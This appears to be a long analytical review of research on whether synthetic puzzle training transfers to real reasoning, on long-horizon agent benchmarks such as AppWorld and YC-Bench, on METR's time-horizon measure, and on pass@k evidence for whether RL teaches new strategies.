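In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, by rewarding it only for putting its answer between the two tags that the grading program looks for, whether or not the answer was right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the model's F1 score rose from 0.02 to 0.43. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one. Any puzzle training that used the same tags could have produced much of this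 gain, which would have looked like transfer from the puzzles.

A transfer experiment needs a comparison model that learns only the answer format. All the models should get the same amount of training, since a longer run may raise scores whatever the puzzles contain. A run with random rewards shows how much of a gain comes from RL itself. Finally, researchers should train another copy of the model on real examples of the target task, to find out whether puzzles help as much as training on the task itself.

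### Fictional people and real articles

Kabra and colleagues studied multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. One of their training sets, PhantomWiki, consists of encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, divided into 31 separate worlds of 25 people each. To answer a typical question, the model must find the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching. HotpotQA questions have a similar structure but are about the real world. For one of them, the model must name the towns that merged with Yodobashi to form the ward an electronics chain is named after.

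The other three training sets were less like the target. One contained arithmetic word problems with up to 20 operations. The other two came from Reasoning Gym. In one of these, the model worked out how two members of a family tree are related, and in the other it used a group's statements about one another to work out who was lying. The researchers trained four models of up to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 examples from each set. They then tested the models on five sets of multi-hop questions and supplied the necessary text along with some irrelevant paragraphs.

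Kabra and colleagues report gains on all five question sets. Scores for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, rose by between 56% and 131% after training on PhantomWiki. These percentages are relative to low starting scores. On MuSiQue, for instance, the model started at 0.14, so even a 131% gain would raise its score only to 0.32.

Training on invented facts can't have raised the model's scores by teaching it about the real people and places in the test questions. To separate the effect of learning to combine facts from that of learning to format answers, the researchers rewarded all four models for format alone. This table compares the HotpotQA scores of two of them after different kinds of training. The last two columns both show results after training on the arithmetic problems.

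| Model | Before training | RL for format only | Imitating worked solutions | RL for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The smaller model clearly gains more from RL on arithmetic than from the format reward. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. Kabra and colleagues write that the format reward does not help the Qwen3 models, but this model's score rose by 0.05 with the format reward, more than half of its gain from RL on arithmetic. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.03 difference between the two gains could be chance.

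Other evidence also suggested that the models learned to combine facts. After training, they answered questions about new fictional people more accurately, including questions that needed more steps than any in the training set. On two of the real question sets, Qwen3-0.6B's written reasoning also included more of the correct intermediate answers. We would expect this from a model that follows the chain of facts, but also from one that simply quotes more of the supplied text.

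Training the same models on 10,000 real questions produced larger gains than training on PhantomWiki, and scores on each question set improved most after training on examples of its own kind. The main argument for puzzles is therefore their low cost, since a program can generate unlimited numbers of them and grade the answers automatically.

The benefit was also less consistent in two stronger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because of limited memory, the researchers sampled only 8 answers per question for the first and 4 for the second, compared with 16 for most of the smaller models, which may have made the training less effective. The stronger models may also have already learned most of what they could learn from such puzzles.

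### Five kinds of logic

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the training puzzles. (This is a different group from the developers of FLARE and of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.) The paper's puzzle generator, ScaleLogic, starts from four possible conclusions and builds a proof of each one backwards, adding the premises it needs, then the premises for those, up to a chosen depth. It then breaks three proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule in each. The model is given all the facts and rules in shuffled order and has to pick the conclusion that still follows, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Properties have random five-letter names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

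The puzzles come in five levels, each of which keeps the rules of the previous ones and adds a new kind.

| Level | New kind of rule | Greatest training depth | Growth of training cost, γ | Best benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Alice is a cat, she is a mammal | 96 | 1.05 | 52.00% |
| + Conjunction | If she has fur and is a vertebrate, she is a mammal | 28 | 1.67 | 51.96% |
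| + Negation | If she is a mammal, she is not a bird | 28 | 1.77 | 53.92% |
| + Disjunction | If she is a pet, she is a cat or a dog | 20 | 2.11 | 56.18% |
| + Quantification | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 14 | 2.60 | 60.05% |

The fourth column describes how the number of training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with the proof depth $D$:

$$T = aD^{\gamma}.$$

Doubling the proof depth roughly doubled the training needed at the simplest level and multiplied it by six at the richest. Most of these fits use only one training run per depth and cover a limited range of depths, so they may not hold for much deeper proofs.

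The last column gives the average score on eight ordinary benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science. The model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 49.39% before training. Training on the simplest logic raised this average by less than three points, however deep the proofs became, while training on the richest raised it by 10.66 points. The gain varied greatly across benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and pass@8, the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

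| Benchmark | Correct before | Correct after | Pass@8 before | Pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.67 | 43.75 | 40.00 | 66.67 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.00 | 80.63 | 87.50 | 97.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.00 | 31.25 | 40.00 | 53.33 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.32 | 64.39 | 71.36 | 79.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 68.45 | 77.00 | 78.60 | 89.80 |
| MATH-500 | 83.93 | 91.48 | 93.60 | 98.00 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.55 | 48.17 | 76.26 | 72.22 |
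| Minerva | 40.21 | 43.70 | 50.74 | 52.57 |

The two AIME sets and the AMC set come from American mathematics competitions and contain only 100 questions in total. But they account for more than half of the gain in the average, because each benchmark counts equally. The fall in pass@8 on GPQA-Diamond probably matters little. The test is multiple-choice with four options, so eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time, and the fall may only mean that the model's answers became less varied.

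The model also improved on other puzzles. A version trained with the richest logic at depth 8 rose from 64.70% to 75.10% on ZebraLogic, a collection of Zebra puzzles. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.93% to 60.53% on the eight benchmarks, about as much as the smaller model.

### Depth, training time and reward

Richer logic also took longer to learn, so the larger gain could have come from more training. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the levels in two ways. With proofs of similar depth, the gain rose from 0.49 points for the simplest logic to 8.10 for the richest. With about 100 training steps at every level, the gain rose from 2.32 points to 6.33, even though the simplest puzzles had proofs 96 steps deep and the richest had proofs only 8 steps deep. The kind of logic in the proofs evidently mattered more than their depth for improving the benchmark scores.

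They then kept the richest puzzles at depth 8 and changed the kind of training.

| Training | Correct on new ScaleLogic puzzles | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35% | 49.39% |
| RL for correct answers | 90.30% | 55.72% |
| RL for format only | 37.43% | 49.36% |
| RL with random rewards | 32.17% | 48.06% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.30% | 24.08% |

Format and general effects of RL therefore can't explain the gain. The imitation result is a useful warning, since the model with the best puzzle score had lost half of its accuracy on everything else. Wang and colleagues included this run to test whether mere exposure to the puzzles would help, but the training did so much damage that it would have hidden any benefit.

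They also checked whether the RL model's reasoning supported its answers by running a theorem prover on about 89,000 statements from responses that had reached the right conclusion. Of these statements, 94.6% followed from the facts given. The model had learned to make valid deductions even though its training rewarded only the final choice.

But none of the controls tests whether writing longer answers is enough to raise the benchmark scores. The model's average response to a puzzle grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training at depth 8, while the format reward shortened responses to 900 tokens and the random reward to 1,200. Responses also tended to grow most with richer logic, so the comparison between levels doesn't separate the effect of the logic from the effect of length either. The model was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, which leaves out the long workings it can produce in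 its thinking mode. RL on logic puzzles may have partly restored those workings. Testing the untrained model in its thinking mode would have been an easy way to examine this.

An example that Wang and colleagues give from MATH-500 fits either explanation. The problem asks how many whole numbers $k$ from −500 to 500 give $\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$ exactly one real solution. Removing the logarithms gives

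$$x^2 + (4-k)x + 4 = 0.$$

This has a single root when $k$ is 0 or 8, and the untrained model stopped there and answered 2. The trained model ruled out $k = 0$ and wrote that a quadratic can have two roots of which only one is permitted. For any negative $k$, both roots are negative and their product is 4, so one lies between −2 and 0 and the other below −2, where $\log(x+2)$ does not exist. All 500 negative values therefore count, and with $k = 8$ the answer is 501. The trained model got this right in seven of eight attempts and the untrained model in none. Either the trained model had learned to look for missing cases, or its answers had become long enough for it to come across one.

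The best run trained on logic puzzles for 414 steps. The study does not compare this with training on real data, so it leaves open whether the puzzles helped more than 414 steps of mathematics problems would have.

### Three times the training depth

Wang and colleagues tested the models on ScaleLogic itself, using proofs deeper than any in their training and allowing up to 32,768 tokens so that long answers would not be cut short. Models trained on deeper proofs could also solve deeper new ones, but the two trained on the deepest proofs in the richest logic, up to 12 and 14 steps, fell to about chance at roughly three times those depths. The experiment does not distinguish between two possible causes of this decline: small errors that accumulate over a long proof, as they can on the Tower of Hanoi, and a failure to organize the proof.

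Wang and colleagues see their results as evidence that failures in long reasoning do not come from the transformer architecture itself. Their results on the simplest level support this claim to some extent. Finding a chain of implications amounts to finding a path through a graph, the kind of problem on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed. RL produced a model that could follow chains of 96 steps. But that model could write out its working before answering, whereas the earlier networks had to produce the path immediately. The two studies also trained their models differently, so the training, the written working or both could explain the difference in results.

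### Toy tasks for comparing architectures

Toy tasks can also be used to compare network designs, as Allen-Zhu (2025) did in *Physics of Language Models*. This use doesn't depend on transfer from puzzles to ordinary questions. University researchers often compare designs by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Allen-Zhu found that at this scale, changing only the random seed could shift a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points, at least as much as many reported improvements. The gap between designs can be much larger on a well-chosen toy task, where one may score 90% and another 5%.

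Allen-Zhu set four criteria for choosing such tasks. A task must require several stages of computation, which rules out copying. It must test what a network works out internally, without written steps. It should not depend on inputs longer than those in training, because results on longer inputs vary too much with the random seed. And it should exercise a skill that matters in practice and that people would not hand over to a tool such as a calculator.

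These criteria led to five tasks. They test how many steps a network can chain, how many dependencies it can track at once, how many facts it can store, how well it computes with stored facts, and how well it learns nested grammatical structure. In the first task, called Depo, the network receives a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item that comes a given number of links after a specified starting item.

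The main finding concerns a small addition that Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers by which the network represents token $t$ at some stage, the layer mixes in the three preceding tokens:

$$h'_t = \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

The network learns the weights $w_i$ in training, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the version Allen-Zhu tested, these layers add about half a percent to the parameter count. On one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero at four links, while the same network with Canon layers scored above 50% at eight. Allen-Zhu describes this as faster learning, since the ordinary network might catch up with enough training.

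Allen-Zhu then trained models on real text to see whether the rankings from the toy tasks held, and some did. Transformers without the usual encoding of word order failed on both the toy tasks and real text, and recovered on both when Canon layers were added. Designs that use less compute by compressing earlier text into a fixed amount of memory were worse than transformers at chaining steps in the toy tasks and at retrieving facts from real passages. But the largest toy result did not show up at this scale, where a standard transformer performed about equally well with and without Canon layers. Every model also scored only 30% to 36% on questions that required two links, where guessing would give about a third. Allen-Zhu reports that preliminary runs with up to 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens do show a clear advantage for transformers with Canon layers.

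This is reasonable evidence that toy tasks can help researchers decide which designs are worth an expensive test. But it only shows how architectures compare with each other, and a model built on the best of them may still not plan well.

### Backtracking and open-ended plans

None of these studies varied only whether the training puzzles require backtracking. The ScaleLogic puzzles never require it, because a solver can start from the given facts and apply every rule whose conditions hold, though other methods may run into dead ends. Even a statement like "a cat or a dog" requires no guessing, because the generator always supplies either a fact that excludes one of the two or a rule that leads from each to the same conclusion. The best transfer result in this section therefore came from puzzles that deduction alone can solve, as it can the filtered Sudokus of Shah and colleagues.

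Wang and colleagues also trained the same model on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which guessing is the standard approach. The solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is satisfied. With 12 variables and 36 clauses, 105 steps of RL raised the benchmark average to 54.10%, compared with 55.72% after 98 steps on ScaleLogic at depth 8. Smaller 3-SAT puzzles, with 10 variables, had already given an average of 54.15%.

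These figures provide no evidence that puzzles with more backtracking transfer better, but they test the idea poorly. The two kinds of puzzle differ in wording, length and form of answer. The 3-SAT puzzles also may not have required much backtracking. If the clauses were random, about 33 of the 4,096 possible assignments would satisfy all 36 of them, so a solver would have many ways to succeed. A proper experiment would use one kind of puzzle throughout and match the two training sets for length, initial accuracy and amount of training, so that they differed only in whether a given solver has to guess. Cai and colleagues' preliminary result on MATH doesn't test the idea either, because they varied the errors shown in worked solutions rather than what the problems required.

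The target tasks also limit the conclusions. AIME answers are whole numbers, GPQA-Diamond answers are one of four options, and HotpotQA answers are usually a name or a short phrase. Some of these questions are very hard, and a competition problem may require trying an approach and abandoning it. But each question includes everything the model needs, and a program can grade the answer immediately. Neither transfer study required a model to decide what to find out, act on incomplete information, or deal with the effects of an early choice on many later ones.

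## Language model agents in long simulated and real tasks

Suppose someone asks a language model agent to settle up after a shared dinner by requesting taxi money from the roommates and paying Nancy for the food. The agent has to find out who the roommates are, and it doesn't know at the start that the payment app will reject every request until it has logged in. If it pays the wrong Nancy, recognizing the mistake won't undo the payment.

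Long tasks can add several difficulties that puzzles lack. Some relevant facts are hidden, and the agent may have to work out what the goal is. An early choice can cause trouble months later, and the agent can't always undo it. Often no solver exists that can compute the right answer. Few tests of agents include all of these difficulties.

### Revising a plan and reversing an action

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, built an agent around the distinction between revising a plan and undoing an action. Erasing a wrong digit from a Sudoku does both, but an agent that has sent a payment can only revise its plan. They call one of the agent's operations backtracking, but it returns the agent to an earlier goal without undoing anything the agent has done, so plan revision is a better name.

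The agent builds on ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, and adds a stack of goals. The whole task is at the bottom of the stack and the current goal is at the top. Before starting on a goal, and again after a failed action or an important change, the model checks whether the goal still serves the task and whether the agent can achieve it now. If a step is missing, the agent puts it on top of the stack and does it first. If the goal no longer serves the task, the agent drops it and returns to the one below. After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model diagnoses the cause and then adds a missing step, tries again or goes back a level.

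The dinner task comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, the ReAct agent kept sending requests without logging in, or tried to log in with wrongly formatted details, until it ran out of steps. It passed one of the task's ten checks. After the first rejection, the agent with the goal stack added the login as a missing step, and it passed all ten checks.

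The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with ReAct and then with the goal stack. ALFWorld is the simulated household in which FLARE was tested, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3 → 35.7 | 8.6 → 30.7 | 81.3 → 87.3 | 33.2 → 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 → 50.0 | 30.2 → 31.7 | 85.1 → 94.8 | 50.7 → 57.4 |
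| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1 → 66.1 | 56.1 → 60.0 | 84.3 → 94.8 | 57.8 → 71.6 |

Every score rose, but GPT-4o's gains on AppWorld amount to two tasks out of 168 and six out of 417. Both agents were allowed the same number of steps but not the same amount of computation, and on the hard AppWorld tasks Qwen used about twice as many tokens with the goal stack as without it. The new agent could also consult summaries of its earlier attempts, which the ReAct agent didn't have. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation or the summaries. The stack didn't help by itself. When Liu and colleagues kept it but removed the diagnosis of failures, GPT-4o completed 39.3% of the normal AppWorld tasks, well below plain ReAct.

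Depending on the model and the difficulty, the agents added a missing step in 34% to 94% of AppWorld tasks but went back to an earlier goal in only 4% to 27%. They went back more often on the hard tasks. Puzzles that force a solver to guess give practice in abandoning a wrong choice, the rarer repair here. The more common repair was discovering an unstated requirement, and puzzles with complete rules have no such requirements.

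### A company run for a year

Actions in AppWorld mostly succeed or fail at once. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task where the effects of bad decisions take longer to appear. The agent runs a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward. Finishing a contract earns money and the client's trust, but permanently raises the salary of everyone who worked on it. Trust can cut the work on that client's later contracts by up to half. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment.

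About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent is never told which clients these are, so it has to notice that their contracts keep failing. It also sees only the last 20 turns of its conversation, and has to write anything it wants to remember for longer in a notepad that is included in every prompt.

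He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only three consistently ended the year with more than they started with. The table shows those three and three others whose behaviour the researchers examined.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes per 100 turns | Average contracts under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
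| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Three runs are too few to rank models that finish close together. One of Opus's runs ended with $750,000, so Opus's $60,000 lead over GLM-5 means little. The difference between the top three and the rest is much larger.

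The models failed in different ways. In one run, Sonnet wrote down a correct formula for checking whether it could meet a deadline and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. Grok noted that its money was running out, and with six days of funds left it took work from a client whose contracts had always failed. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands all year. It accepted 12 trap contracts, failed every one, and still made a profit. Even Opus, which kept a blacklist of clients, accepted a contract from one of them in August.

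He and colleagues blame the trap clients for 47% of bankruptcies. Their table lists 14 bankruptcies, and 47% of 14 isn't a whole number, so the figure probably refers to failed contracts. In many of the other failures, the agent assigned too few people or the wrong ones, although it could look up everyone's productivity and the amount of work.

Much of what went wrong was a failure to look something up or to follow a rule the model had just written, so it isn't obvious that these are failures of long-term planning. One command lists every client's past successes and failures, and the models had instructions to check it, so an agent could spot a bad client without remembering anything from months earlier. The models also had instructions to run several contracts at once when possible, which may have encouraged Sonnet's habit of taking on too many, though the instructions included a warning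 that employees work more slowly when split between contracts.

He and colleagues found that notepad use was the strongest predictor of success. But Sonnet went bankrupt twice despite writing notes more often than GLM-5. A capable model may both write more notes and run the company better, so the notes may not cause the success. Taking the notepad away from Opus would have tested this directly.

YC-Bench also has several of the limits of a toy task. The instructions state the goal, the commands and most of the rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. The agent can't hire anyone, and nothing unexpected happens apart from the trap clients. The task is open-ended in a few limited ways: some information is hidden, consequences are delayed, and the agent can't replay a bad month. The researchers compared the models with a simple program that always takes the best-paid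 contract and assigns everyone to it. They had no optimal strategy to compare with, so it is unclear how much more than $1.27 million was possible.

### One model with two scores

Unlike agents in YC-Bench, which are given the goal of making money, players in the games of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover even what counts as winning. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, published a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and, on the same day, a second score of 99.9%.

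The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, controls how much of the earlier play the model receives, and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gave the lower score. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context over a long session.

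The harness can't play without a model, so the software didn't solve the extra games on its own. But 62.7% doesn't measure the model's ability alone either, because the Standard harness also makes choices about memory that may suit some models better than others. The lower score is the fairer basis for comparing Astra with a competitor, and the higher one is the better guide to what OpenAI's complete system could do on these games. A researcher could test how much the added features contribute by giving them to a weaker model. If it improved by a similar amount, the features would be generally useful, but if it barely improved, they would depend on something that Astra can do and the weaker model can't.

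The same problem arises in YC-Bench. When He and colleagues let the models see 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%. GPT-5.4 did worse, because it issued fewer commands per turn and completed over 60% fewer contracts. No single amount of memory was best for every model, so the choice of setting can change their ranking even when all of them use the same one. In the goal-stack experiments, software alone more than tripled Qwen's success rate on the hard AppWorld tasks. An agent's score depends on both the model and its setup, so showing that a model has acquired a new ability requires a comparison in which the setup stays fixed.

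### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR has skilled people do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, one can write the curve as

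$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ is 1, the chance is 80% for tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

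Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This excludes some, but not all, of the padding that lengthens a puzzle without requiring deeper reasoning.

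Human working time doesn't measure planning depth. A programmer can spend a whole day reading documentation and writing routine code without making a choice whose value stays unclear for long. In debugging, a test usually shows within minutes whether a repair worked, and the programmer can restore the previous version if it didn't. But someone might spend five minutes choosing a database that causes trouble for years. METR's measure adds up the time spent reading, typing and thinking, so a five-minute decision counts as five minutes regardless of its consequences.

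The difficulty of a task for AI systems does not rise evenly with the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

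The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate of a horizon. In a pseudonymous post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treated the human task times, which METR had taken as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

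### Readings beyond 16 hours

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate reliably the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, including some the model can do and some it can't. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the few remaining failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

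Horizon estimates are sensitive to how the curve is fitted. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. An estimate far above 16 hours would therefore mostly reflect how the statisticians extended the curve.

In November 2026, METR released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment.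 When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are second-hand, but they concern the kind of work that the original tasks left out, where no program can grade the answer.

The time horizon provides evidence of recovery from errors, which puzzle scores do not. The 2025 study attributed the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Agents that complete tasks of several hours have to notice and correct errors, often repeatedly. The evidence is good for tasks where feedback comes quickly and most steps are reversible, but much weaker for recovery from a bad decision that looks fine for a year.

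### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is one of the few company publications that report success rates for the work staff give to agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of OpenAI researchers' tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

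The kind of work made a large difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. October's success rate was only 11 percentage points lower on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one. These figures don't separate the effects of length and kind of work, since the kinds of work may also differ in length. But they fit the idea that a long task can be easy if it involves few decisions, as monitoring a training run often does.

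OpenAI produced these figures itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

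Part of this gap comes from counting time in two different ways. METR's human testers are new to each task, while a company's researchers know their own systems and, by an estimate Naam cites, might finish the same work up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's adjustment for vague or impossible requests, and the benchmark horizons are projections rather than METR measurements. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but Naam makes a good case that a horizon measured on clean, automatically graded tasks overstates what agents can do reliably inside a company.

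### Do puzzle scores predict agent performance?

If puzzles measure an ability that long tasks depend on, models that do better on puzzles should also do better as agents. No published study appears to correlate puzzle scores with agent performance across many models.

Such a correlation would be easy to find but hard to interpret, because newer, larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, each additional five points on this index goes with roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A puzzle score that rose with general capability would therefore correlate with the time horizon even if nothing in the puzzle resembled an agent's work.

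A study would have to remove the influence of general capability. If $p$ is the puzzle score, $a$ the agent score and $g$ a general index, the partial correlation is

$$r_{pa\cdot g} = \frac{r_{pa} - r_{pg}\,r_{ag}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pg}^2)(1-r_{ag}^2)}}.$$

If puzzle and agent scores have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the general index, their partial correlation controlling for the index is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. Among models of equal general capability, puzzle scores would be practically useless for predicting agent performance. The index must exclude the puzzle and agent tests being compared, or controlling for it would remove part of the relationship the calculation is meant to find.

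The number of models also matters. With 12 models, as in YC-Bench, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Versions of one company's model are not fully independent cases, so a convincing study would need dozens of models from different developers, all tested with the same harness.

GPT-5 comes close to refuting a stronger claim, that a model with poor puzzle scores can't do useful work on long tasks. This claim is easier to test because one clear exception would refute it. GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30% of Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-tile puzzles without feedback, but METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours.

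Models in the puzzle experiment were not allowed to use code, whereas METR's agents had tools and could run the code they wrote. The sliding-tile result is still relevant to an agent that must track a changing situation without such help, but it is a poor reason to expect failure from an agent that can store the state in a file, test each step and correct its mistakes.

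## Controlled tests for strategies the starting model lacked

Showing that a model has acquired a strategy it previously lacked requires a comparison with the same model before training and a way to find out what that earlier model could already do. None of the puzzle or agent scores above can establish this.

Shah and colleagues trained their Sudoku network from scratch by next-token prediction. Most studies that make this comparison instead apply RL to a model that already has some competence. RL provides no worked solutions and rewards only answers the model itself writes, so the model can't simply have copied a strategy from the new training data. Researchers disagree about whether the strategies that appear after RL were already in the starting model.

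### What a score of zero means

The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An answer with probability 0.001 therefore appears at least once in 1,024 samples about 64% of the time.

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
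|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row may still have a small chance of solving it. At 95% confidence, $k$ failures only rule out success probabilities above roughly $3/k$, which is 0.3% for 1,024 attempts and 2.3% for 128. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model ordinarily gives every token a positive probability, so any answer of finite length could appear. Even when sampling shows that a correct answer is too rare to be useful, it can't show that the answer is impossible. It also can't show whether the strategy behind an answer was in the training data.

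High scores can also mislead because random guesses are sometimes right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time and would "solve" about 64% of the problems at pass@1,024. Comparisons at very large k therefore require checking the reasoning or using tasks, such as programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass.

### Base models that catch up

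The dispute took its current form with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Other groups had released most of the RL-trained models. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

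The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per question. In a training run by the researchers themselves, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

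RL can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy rises from 1% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

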